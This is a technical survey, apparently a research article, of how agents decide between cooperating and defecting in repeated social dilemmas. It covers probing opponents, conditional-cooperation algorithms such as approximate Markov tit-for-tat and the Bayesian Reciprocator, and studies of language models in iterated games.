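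If the players know which round is the last, a defection in that round can't lead to retaliation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play social dilemmas and other games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models knew the number of rounds in advance. In the cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. An agent that expects every opponent to defect at the end would be wrong about some of them.

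### Which types is an agent likely to meet?

The thresholds are useful only if the agent has some idea of how common each type is. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after the other player had cooperated and after it had defected. These are the rates for four of the models:

| | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% |
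| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| **LLaMA 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls the first a strict reciprocator, the second a grudge-holder and the third an unconditional defector. LLaMA, the only model that cooperated more after a defection, fits none of these groups. No group cooperates unconditionally, so a selfish agent that expected to meet only models like these would have little reason to look for an opponent to exploit. Against an opponent with Claude Opus 4.6's rates that cooperates in the first round, always cooperating would earn about 28.1 at γ = 0.9, and always defecting about 14.2.

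The rates do not show whether the grudge-holders hold grudges. Neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger cooperates immediately after a defection, so a rate near zero fits both. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see whether the model resumes cooperating once the other player does. This difference matters a great deal to an agent considering a trial defection.

Affonso's figures also combine rounds from different games, and the newest models played each opponent only once per game. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time but the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%, so experience with one version can be a poor guide to the next.

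### The price of a probe

So far the agent has had to choose one policy for the whole game. It could instead defect once to see whether the opponent retaliates, which more rounds of cooperation wouldn't show.

In the experiments of *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learning agents chose partners based on their neighbours' past actions. Defectors that saw only these actions could not distinguish cooperators from retaliators, so they couldn't count on profiting from trying to exploit a neighbour. Unconditional cooperators are therefore safer when they are hard to tell from retaliators.

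Suppose the agent defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it copies that cooperative move in round three, so the two can begin cooperating. From then on, the agent plays the best response to the opponent type it has identified.

| | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round one: agent defects** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Round two: agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
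| **Each later round** | 4, by defecting | 3, by cooperating | 1, by defecting |
| **Discounted total** | 39.1 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| **Compared with always cooperating** | +9.1 | −1.7 | −17.9 |

If the opponent is either an unconditional cooperator or tit-for-tat, the probe raises the expected return when the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above 1.7/10.8, or 16%. If the alternative is grim trigger, the chance has to be above 17.9/27, or 66%.

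When the agent considers both kinds of retaliator possible, it can't tell them apart in round two, because both defect. It has to cooperate again in round three to avoid a new conflict with tit-for-tat, which raises the loss against grim trigger to 18.7. If the two retaliators are equally likely, the probe raises the agent's expected return when the chance that the opponent is an unconditional cooperator is above 53%.

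The probe makes the 63% rule from the regret table less important. At even odds between an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 and always defecting earns 26.5 on average. The probe earns 33.7, and an agent that knew the opponent's type from the start would earn 35. Even an agent that is nearly sure it can exploit the opponent should watch for retaliation. If it defects twice and then makes peace only if the opponent has retaliated, it does as well as permanent defection against an unconditional cooperator, and against tit-for-tat it earns 26.8 where permanent defection earns 13.

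If the agent can learn about the opponent only from this game, it does not benefit from postponing a worthwhile probe, because each round of delay multiplies the expected gain by 0.9. Waiting can help if the agent may see how the opponent reacts to someone else's defection in the meantime.

With a shorter horizon, the agent has less time to use what it learns, but it also loses less by provoking retaliation. At γ = 0.5, the same probe gains 1.5 against an unconditional cooperator, loses 0.5 against tit-for-tat and loses 1.5 against grim trigger. The threshold for probing therefore rises to 25% if the alternative is tit-for-tat and falls to 50% if it is grim trigger.

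A long run of mutual defection can also hide the opponent's type, because tit-for-tat, a permanent defector and a grim trigger that has already seen a defection all respond by defecting. Cooperating for two rounds shows whether the opponent is tit-for-tat. At γ = 0.9, this test gains 17 if it is and loses 1.9 otherwise, so the test is worthwhile when the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 10%.

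*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) shows both ambiguities in a language model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies, including the four standard ones. It saw the last ten rounds and was told that after each round there was a 70% chance of another. At each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the experimenters measured the probability it gave to each type of opponent and to defecting.

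Against the unconditional cooperator, the model's average probability for the right type rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Against grim trigger, the average probability for the right type never rose above 0.29. Against tit-for-tat, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 as mutual defections filled the ten-round record and the model gave more probability to the opponent being a permanent defector.

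With a payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator and γ = 0.7, a deliberate probe in that game, one defection followed by a cooperative move, would have lowered the discounted return by only 0.1 against tit-for-tat. It would have lowered the return by about 3.4 against grim trigger and raised it by about 5.3 against an unconditional cooperator. The model's defections did reveal information, but it often failed to restore cooperation afterwards.

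### Planning what to learn

Reinforcement learners usually explore by taking random actions. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) has its agent, Predictor, start with random moves to improve its model of the opponent. This is risky against an opponent that doesn't forgive. If each move is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, five moves have a 97% chance of including a defection, after which an opponent playing grim trigger will defect for the rest of the game.

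In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) combined a learned model of the opponent with an exploration strategy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learning agents, and exploration improved its results significantly.

A year later, *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) replaced the single model with a probability distribution over several models. Its agent looks ahead and judges each action by its long-run effect on the agent's payoff and knowledge of the opponent. For the trial defection, the agent weighs the payoff of 4, the possible retaliation and the value of knowing the opponent's type, using the probability of each type. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed other exploration methods.

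How far ahead the agent looks can change whether it cooperates. In one of Predictor's calculations, the agent would defect if it considered only the current turn, but when it considers two turns, its best plan is to cooperate and then defect. Looking further ahead doesn't always lead to cooperation, though. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes a Bayesian learner that, even when looking nine moves ahead, failed to learn to cooperate with two-tits-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row.

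With the payoffs used here, nine rounds would be enough to make up for the initial losses from cooperating with two-tits-for-tat. Starting from mutual defection, the learner would get nothing in the first two rounds, then 3 per round and 4 for a final defection, for a total of 22. Continued defection would earn 9. But if the opponent turned out to be a permanent defector, the learner would lose 3 before it found out. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the learner gives two-tits-for-tat a probability of at least 19%. A learner that spreads its belief over a very large number of possible opponents may give the correct one a much lower probability, and seeing the opponent defect while it defects itself doesn't raise that probability.

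### Robots that steer people towards revealing choices

In richer environments, an agent may be able to learn another's goal without hostile actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a robot that steers a person towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently.

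The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a set of policies for each, and uses Bayesian inference to update its belief after each action it sees. To measure how revealing a situation *s* is, it adds up the differences between the action probabilities that each pair of goals predicts:

M(*s*) = sum of D(π_g, π_h) over all pairs of goals *g* and *h*

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can find M by simply counting the pairs of types that would make different moves. After mutual cooperation, an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate, so M = 0. After the agent's first defection, only the unconditional cooperator still cooperates, so two of the three pairs differ and M = 2. If the agent then cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates again while grim trigger keeps defecting, so the last pair now differs too.

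Before each move, the robot looks several steps ahead and scores the possible futures by how well they advance its task and how much they would reveal. It makes the first move towards the best one, watches the person's response and plans again.

The first test was a cooking task with 30 recipes. A robot and a person took turns, and only the person knew which recipe they were making. The robot preferred actions that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. Once these were done, the person had to do something more specific. For example, if the ingredients on the table could make either a salad or a stew, the robot could finish gathering them and leave the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan.

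In simulation, the recipes took 18.7 steps on average without mistakes. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| **Steering with the full history of actions** | 0.70 |
| **Maximising information gain** | 7.02 |
| **Steering without the history** | 9.46 |
| **Bayesian delegation** | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information gain often took specific actions that didn't belong to the person's recipe. Bayesian delegation, which updates its beliefs but doesn't steer the person, acted on early guesses that were often wrong. The full method usually made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task. Its scoring rule favours both widely useful actions and informative situations, and it did better than versions that used only one of these two criteria.

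Ghose and colleagues also ran two cooking trials with a physical robot. The full method took one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the other methods took seven to ten. One of the researchers played the human partner in both trials, so the trials show the method can run on a real robot but give little evidence of how other people would respond.

In the second test, a game of hide-and-seek, the robot tried to catch a hider whose route it didn't know, and both could see only part of the map. The robot showed itself to make the hider flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight. The hider returned to its planned route, and the robot could work out the hider's destination from the direction it took.

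In all four simulated environments, the steering robot caught the hider faster than a robot that explored at random or one that only tried to get closer. In 30 trials with physical robots, steering took 27 time steps on average. Random exploration took 39 steps longer and direct pursuit 24 steps longer. In these physical trials, a researcher drove the hider along one of six routes already on the robot's list.

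Probing had less of a downside in both tests than it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fetching a spoon is useful for many recipes, so the cooking robot could learn about the person's goal while helping. The hide-and-seek robot provoked its opponent, but the hider was already trying to avoid it and went back to the same route once the robot was out of sight. A hider that changed its plan after every sighting would have been much harder to predict. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout.

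## How can an agent switch between cooperating and defecting during play?

Tit-for-tat switches between cooperating and defecting by copying the opponent's last move. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is a single action and each player sees what the other did. In games like Gathering and Apple-Pear, cooperation takes many steps, and an opponent that seems to defect may have made a mistake. An agent there needs a cooperative policy, a defecting policy, and a rule for switching between them that tolerates some apparent defections.

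### Tit-for-tat for complex games

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents an agent that switches between cooperating and defecting, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Before the game, it learns a policy for each by playing against a copy of itself. The copies learn to defect when each maximises its own reward, and to cooperate when each maximises the sum of the two rewards.

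During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what the opponent gains by departing from it. For each action *a* that the opponent takes, the agent adds

debit = Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*_C)

where *a*_C is the action that the cooperative policy recommends and Q is the opponent's expected return if both agents cooperate from then on. To estimate the debit, the agent simulates many continuations of the game from each of the two actions and compares the opponent's average rewards. When the account passes a threshold, the agent defects for *k* steps, with *k* just large enough that the opponent loses more than it gained. It then clears the account and cooperates again.

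In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, an opponent that defects against a cooperator gains 4 − 3 = 1. It loses 2 when a round of mutual defection replaces one of mutual cooperation, so one round of punishment outweighs the gain. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5, the opponent would gain 2. One round of punishment would only cancel this gain, so the agent would defect for two rounds.

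Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if mutual cooperation is sufficiently better than mutual defection in every state, a fully informed opponent does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The proof assumes that the agent's Q-values are exact and that the opponent can't do better than defect while the agent is punishing it.

Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating only after the opponent cooperates, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent resumes after *k* steps regardless of what the opponent does. This prevents endless mutual retaliation, but a permanent defector can exploit the agent again after every punishment. With one-round punishments in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a defector would average a payoff of 2.5 per round and the agent 0.5. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

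The test game was Coins, in which two players collect coins on a 5-by-5 grid. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table shows the average total reward of the agent in each row.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against the switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Defector** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
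| **Switching agent** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

An opponent of the switching agent earns about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. Selfish agents learned to cooperate with the switching agent but to exploit an agent that always cooperated. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this learning test only in Coins because training was unstable in their other game, a version of Pong.

They also tried a grim version, which defected permanently once the opponent's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two grim agents earned only 2 each in Coins, no more than two defectors earned. Two cooperative policies can take different routes to the same coins, and the grim agent treats this difference as a defection. The switching agent ignores a detour that gains the opponent nothing, because its debit is about zero.

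The switching agent needs to know the opponent's reward function beforehand, both to learn the cooperative policy and to calculate debits. It doesn't infer the opponent's preferences itself, so in Apple-Pear, blue would have to find out that red prefers pears before using this method. Blue could do this by inverse reinforcement learning, for example, which Lerer and Peysakhovich mention as a direction for future work.

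The debit also doesn't distinguish spite from concession. In the earlier example, a hostile blue took the pear before red arrived, earning 0.5 instead of 1 and leaving red with nothing. Blue's debit would be −0.5, so red's account would record the spiteful move as a concession.

### Judging by rewards received

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed a simpler agent that doesn't need to see the opponent's actions. It compares its own average reward so far with a threshold:

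T = (1 − α) × (average reward when both cooperate) + α × (average reward when only the agent cooperates)

The agent cooperates while its average payoff is above a threshold T and defects while it is below. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. With α = 0.05, the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85.

If the opponent always cooperates, both agents' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the opponent's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T, the opponent ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and only in games where early events don't permanently change the average rewards.

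In shorter games, a cooperative partner can fall below the threshold through bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore simulate many games and set a separate threshold for each time step, based on one of the worse results of mutual cooperation instead of the average. They used the 10th percentile in Fishery, a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but it becomes worth 3 if the agent lets it swim to the other side. The conditional agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped leaving young fish for defectors.

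If an opponent has lowered the agent's average reward, it can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

They compared their agent with approximate Markov tit-for-tat in two versions of Pong. In the first, a player who scores gets 1 and the other loses 2, so the players do best together if neither scores. In the risky version, the other player loses 20 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

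| | Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging by rewards: loss to a defector** | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| **Judging by actions: loss to a defector** | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| **Judging by rewards: opponent's gain from cooperating** | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| **Judging by actions: opponent's gain from cooperating** | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The loss to a defector is how much less the agent earned than a second defector would have. The opponent's gain is the difference between what it earned by always cooperating and by always defecting. In risky Pong, the agent that judged by rewards often detected defection too late, because it lost nothing on most of the opponent's points. In games of 1,000 steps, opponents earned more by defecting against it than by cooperating. The agent that judged by actions did not have to wait for a loss, because it estimated what the opponent could expect to gain from each action. That expected gain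 was the same in both versions of Pong.

An agent that judges its partner by rewards can also punish a partner who cooperated. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a game in which one person divides money by choosing one of two dice, a fair one that usually gives an even split and an unfair one that usually doesn't. If the person chooses the fair die and it happens to produce an uneven split, an agent that looks only at its reward will treat them as a defector.

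### Matching the opponent's degree of cooperation

Both of these agents either cooperate fully or defect fully. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* describes an agent that can also cooperate partially. It uses a weighted average of the action probabilities of a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, and the weight on the cooperative policy is its degree of cooperation. A neural network estimates the opponent's degree of cooperation from recent play. Although the network learned from examples labelled as fully cooperative or fully defecting, its estimates for mixed policies rose almost in proportion to the true degree.

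The agent then sets its own degree of cooperation slightly above its estimate of the opponent's. It loses little reward by doing this against a steady defector. When two such agents meet, each responds to the other's margin by cooperating a little more. In the experiments, they reached full cooperation even when both started by defecting.

The agent updates its estimate of the opponent gradually, moving it only part of the way towards each new estimate. In Gathering, it moved 2% of the way at each step, so it would need about 34 steps to get halfway to a new level. A stray shot with the beam therefore has little effect, but the agent is also slow to notice a real change in the opponent's behaviour. Against an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting, the agent earned more than an agent that always cooperated, and the pair's joint reward was higher than when an agent that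 always defected took its place. Its estimates became less accurate when the opponent switched more often.

The network recognises behaviour that resembles its training examples, but it doesn't estimate how much the opponent cares about the agent. Baumann proposes a "gradual tit-for-tat" in which the agent estimates the weight *w* that the opponent gives to the agent's reward, then gives the opponent's reward the same weight plus a small margin for forgiveness. The agent can estimate *w* from the opponent's actions with Bayes' rule, or work out which *w* would lead to the rewards it has been receiving, with recent rewards counting for more.

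Baumann did not test the proposal, and the second way of estimating *w* reveals little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent always cooperates if *w* is above 1/3 and never does if *w* is below that, so the agent can't use its rewards to tell a weight of 0.4 from a weight of 1. To learn more, the agent would have to see the opponent make choices where the ratio of what the opponent gives up to what the agent gains varies.

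### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent whose concern for another agent depends on what it believes about that agent. The Bayesian Reciprocator maximises

U = own payoff + B × other's payoff

where B is the probability it assigns to the other agent having this same utility function. B does the work of the weight *w*, but it changes during play. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for switching, because it stops cooperating when B becomes too low to justify the cost.

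In the earlier gift example, giving adds −1 + 3B to the agent's utility, so the agent gives when B is above 1/3. If giving 3 meant losing 2 instead of 1, B would have to be above 2/3. The agent will therefore give up more for the same benefit as it becomes more confident that the other is a reciprocator.

The agent starts with a list of types the other agent might be. In the main experiments, these were a reciprocator, an altruist with *w* = 1 and a selfish agent with *w* = 0. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types. Since 0.5 is above 1/3, it begins by giving.

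After each action, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It assumes that every type chooses the action with the highest utility but makes a mistake at a fixed rate, however much is at stake. With a mistake rate of 2.5%, a reciprocating blue would have these beliefs about red:

| | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before either acts** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
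| **Red gives** | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| **Red refuses** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| **Blue refuses, then red gives** | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| **Blue refuses, then red refuses** | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

If red refuses first, blue concludes that red is probably selfish. If red refuses after blue has refused, blue concludes that red is probably a reciprocator, because a reciprocator would stop giving once it no longer trusted blue. To tell retaliation from selfishness, blue has to consider what red believes about blue.

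This could lead to an endless regress, since red's beliefs about blue depend on what red thinks blue believes about red. Earlier methods stop the regress after a few levels, but the number of models still grows exponentially with the number of levels. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead assume that two agents who have watched the same events both know that they have. Blue can then work out red's beliefs by inferring what an outside observer would conclude from everything that both of them have seen. In a larger population, blue needs a separate set of beliefs for each group of agents with its own shared observations, and in the worst case the number of groups doubles with every added agent.

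The same calculation lets the agents recover from mistakes. Suppose blue and red are both reciprocators, and blue refuses by mistake on the first move. Red's B falls to 0.05, so red refuses too. Blue infers that its own refusal caused red's, so its B is still 0.66 and it gives on its next turn. This gift cancels the evidence from the mistaken refusal, so red's B returns to 0.5 and red gives. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would keep refusing until one made another mistake.

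The timing of a mistake matters too. If blue had given once before its mistaken refusal, red's B would have fallen only to 0.5, and red would have kept giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the importance people attach to first impressions.

Reciprocators don't cooperate with an agent they recognise as an altruist. In the fourth row of the table, blue believes that red is almost certainly an altruist. An altruist's utility function differs from blue's, so B is only 0.05 and blue will keep refusing while red keeps giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values only the welfare of its own type.

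Altruists are protected because the Bayesian Reciprocator is slow to recognise them. In tests with 20 interactions, it often identified selfish players after a few, but took longer to distinguish altruists from reciprocators because both start by cooperating. If the only choice were whether to give up 1 so that the other player gains 3, it could never tell them apart while both kept cooperating, and B could not rise above 2/3. A chance to give up 2 so that the other player gains 3 would help, because an altruist would take it and a reciprocator with a B below 2/3 would not. Observing how players treat others also speeds up recognition, since altruists keep giving even to players that everyone knows are selfish.

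### Tournaments with reciprocators

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents, each a reciprocator, an altruist or a selfish agent, to see which types would spread. Agents tended to copy types that earned more, and occasionally switched to a random type. The choices varied in their number of options and in their payoffs, so agents could not have used a strategy defined by two fixed actions. Giving reduced the giver's payoff by 1 on average, the recipient gained about 5 more than the giver lost, and the mistake rate was 2.5%.

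Reciprocators were the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times, and selfish agents were the most common when pairs interacted less. With nine interactions per pair, reciprocators did better than selfish agents as long as the mistake rate was below 30%. Higher mistake rates slow learning, so pairs need to interact more often before reciprocators can succeed.

Reciprocators also succeeded when no pair met more than once, provided that enough of the other players saw what each player did. They could then tolerate mistakes in over 20% of actions, but selfish agents took over once players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions. Misperceptions do more harm because the agents assume that they have all seen the same thing, so they misjudge one another's beliefs when they haven't.

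In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with populations of 100, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against fixed strategies including tit-for-tat and a generous version of it that sometimes forgives defection. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type at nearly all the settings tested. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down when the mistake rate exceeded 10%, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still outperformed them at two to three times that rate.

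These tournaments favoured the Bayesian Reciprocator in two ways. Its list of types included every type it could meet, and it knew what each action was worth to everyone, so it only had to infer how much weight the others gave to each other's payoffs. In Apple-Pear, blue would also have to infer that red likes pears, and a wrong guess could make an act of generosity look like indifference.

### Copying the opponent's strategy

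An agent can also use Bayesian inference to play a form of tit-for-tat that ignores payoffs. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), a player estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after the player has cooperated and after it has defected. At first, the player considers all combinations of the two probabilities equally likely. After each round, it adopts the most probable combination as its own strategy for the next round. It learns to defect against a permanent defector and to play tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat player.

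This makes the player shift gradually from cooperation to defection. As the opponent defects more often, the estimated probabilities fall, and so does the player's own rate of cooperation. One mistaken defection has little effect on an estimate based on many rounds.

Patra and colleagues tested the strategy in games that lasted ten rounds on average. Each game has a rich state, where the benefit of cooperation is ten times its cost, and a poor state, where the benefit is twice the cost. Any defection in the rich state moves both players to the poor one. The player using the strategy estimates separate probabilities for each state.

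A population of Bayesian tit-for-tat players could keep out permanent defectors and most other strategies that seldom returned cooperation in the rich state. It could not keep out unconditional cooperators, or players that used tit-for-tat in the rich state and always cooperated in the poor one. Patra and colleagues explain that two Bayesian players occasionally defect against each other and so earn less together. A Bayesian player picks at random among equally probable strategies, for example when it reaches a state in which it has never seen the opponent act. Two Bayesian players also can't settle on an estimate of each other, because neither has a fixed strategy.

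When Patra and colleagues added Bayesian tit-for-tat to a population of permanent defectors, cooperation increased. But none of the competing strategies in this experiment used tit-for-tat or always cooperated in the rich state, so the result doesn't show that Bayesian inference was better than plain tit-for-tat.

The estimated probabilities also can't be used to predict how the opponent would respond to new payoffs. If giving reduced the giver's payoff by 2 instead of 1, a Bayesian tit-for-tat player would have to relearn the opponent's behaviour, while the Bayesian Reciprocator could recalculate what each type would do.

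### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri and colleagues adapt Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching rule to an agent that sees only its own rewards. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, trains a cooperative and a defecting policy at the same time, using a model of the opponent's responses for both.

The opponent model has three parts. The first is a neural network that summarises the states and both agents' actions so far. The second turns this summary into a latent variable, a set of numbers that represents how the opponent is currently playing. The third uses the latent variable to predict how the opponent would respond to each action the agent might take. Training improves the predictions and penalises sudden changes in the latent variable, so that one unusual move doesn't change it drastically.

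The agent then changes its Q-function in two ways:

Q_C = Q(own action, opponent's action) + α × Q(predicted response, own action)

Q_D = Q(own action, opponent's action) − α × Q(predicted response, own action)

The second term applies the role swap described earlier, putting the opponent's predicted response in place of the agent's own action. If the agent expects the opponent to cooperate in a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Q_C is 3 + 3α for cooperating and 4 + 0α for defecting. The agent learns how the opponent responds, but uses its own reward function to judge what the opponent wants.

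To decide when to defect, the agent keeps a cumulative statistic:

G = max(0, previous G + δ)

Here δ is the value the agent would expect if the opponent followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value it expects given what the opponent actually did. When G passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps. It then resets G to zero and returns to the cooperative policy.

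Suppose the agent's cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and consider only immediate payoffs. The agent then expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 when it cooperates. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 0 and G rises by 2.85. If the opponent cooperates, G falls by 0.15 but not below zero. With a threshold of 5, the agent would ignore a single defection but punish a second one, unless the opponent cooperated for at least five rounds in between.

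δ measures what the agent loses, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit measures what the opponent gains. With δ, the agent can therefore notice an opponent that gives up its own reward to hurt the agent.

Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent against a standard learner trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. The switching agent learned its two policies either beforehand or while playing. The table shows the joint reward per round at the end of training.

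| | Highest possible | Two standard learners | Switching, trained beforehand | Switching, learning during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard learner exploited the agent that could only cooperate, earning 3.7 to the agent's 0.7. When the agent could switch, it punished the learner's defections, which gave the learner a reason to cooperate. This worked because the learner was still learning. Against an opponent that always defects, switching would limit the agent's losses but could not make the opponent cooperate.

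Switching worked less well in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up in which the agents can also zap each other out of action for five rounds.

| | Two standard learners | Always cooperative agent with a standard learner | Switching agent with a standard learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint reward** | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| **Dirt cleaned by the standard learner** | 160 | 160 | 189 |
| **Zaps attempted by the agent** | – | 31,000 | 60,000 |

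The switching agent got the standard learner to clean more, but it also zapped much more often, and a zapped agent can't clean. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching may help less in games where coordination matters more than avoiding exploitation. However, each figure is an average of only five runs, and the joint reward of the always cooperative pair varied by about 5 between runs, so the difference between 16 and 18 could be due to chance.

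### How much defection does each method forgive?

An agent that forgives mistakes will also forgive some deliberate defections. The last two columns of the table show how many times an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect before the agent stops cooperating, if the opponent cooperates for a long time and then switches permanently to defecting.

| | What the agent estimates | What makes it defect | After 100 rounds of cooperation | After 1,000 rounds |
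|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | What the opponent gains by deviating | The total gain passes a threshold | 3 | 3 |
| **Judging by rewards received** | Whether its own rewards fit mutual cooperation | Its average reward falls below a threshold | 6 | 53 |
| **Reciprocal Q-Augmentation** | How the opponent responds to its actions | Its accumulated loss passes a threshold | 2 | 2 |
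| **Bayesian Reciprocator** | The opponent's type | B falls to 1/3 or less | 101 | 1,001 |

The exact numbers depend on the settings. Here, approximate Markov tit-for-tat uses a threshold of 2.5, and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation uses a threshold of 5. The agent that judges by rewards uses α = 0.05. The Bayesian Reciprocator uses a mistake rate of 2.5% and three possible types.

An opponent can't build up credit by cooperating under approximate Markov tit-for-tat, where cooperating as expected adds nothing to the account, or under Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, where G can't fall below zero. The agent that judges by rewards averages them over the whole game, so an opponent that has cooperated for longer can defect more often before the average falls below 2.85. It could defect in almost 5% of all rounds indefinitely.

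The Bayesian Reciprocator is so forgiving because each defection cancels the evidence from only one earlier act of cooperation. If an opponent cooperates 100 times and then defects 50 times in a row, the agent must explain this as either a cooperative opponent making 50 mistakes or a selfish one making 100, because no type on its list cooperates first and defects later. Both explanations are very unlikely, but Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, so the agent still concludes that the opponent is cooperative.

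The agent would react sooner if it included an opponent type that changes its behaviour, or if it gave less weight to old evidence, as the agent that matches degrees of cooperation does. But either change would also make it more likely to retaliate against a cooperative partner that makes several mistakes in a row.

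## What happens when an agent cooperates on a mistaken model?

An agent that tries to cooperate may wrongly expect the other agent to reciprocate, which lets the other agent exploit it. It may be wrong about what the other agent wants, so that its help is useless or harmful. Or the two agents may disagree about what counts as a fair split and end up in conflict even though both mean to cooperate. Conditional cooperation limits exploitation, asking or deferring guards against unwanted help, and an agreed bargaining rule can settle what is fair, but each of these protections has drawbacks.

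### When the other agent doesn't reciprocate

Against a permanent defector in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, an agent that cooperates once to test its partner loses 1 compared with defecting from the start, while an agent that never stops cooperating loses 10. The loss depends mainly on how soon the agent corrects its mistake. If it meets each partner only once, it can't correct the mistake.

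*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) studied how people treat cooperative machines in such single encounters. In its Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The experimenters paid participants for their points and told them whether they were playing a human or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

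The table shows how often people cooperated. In the Reciprocity game, the second player can do the first a favour with no prospect of gain, and the first player then decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them all.

| | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% |
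| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% |
| **Reciprocity, after a favour** | 43% | 22% |

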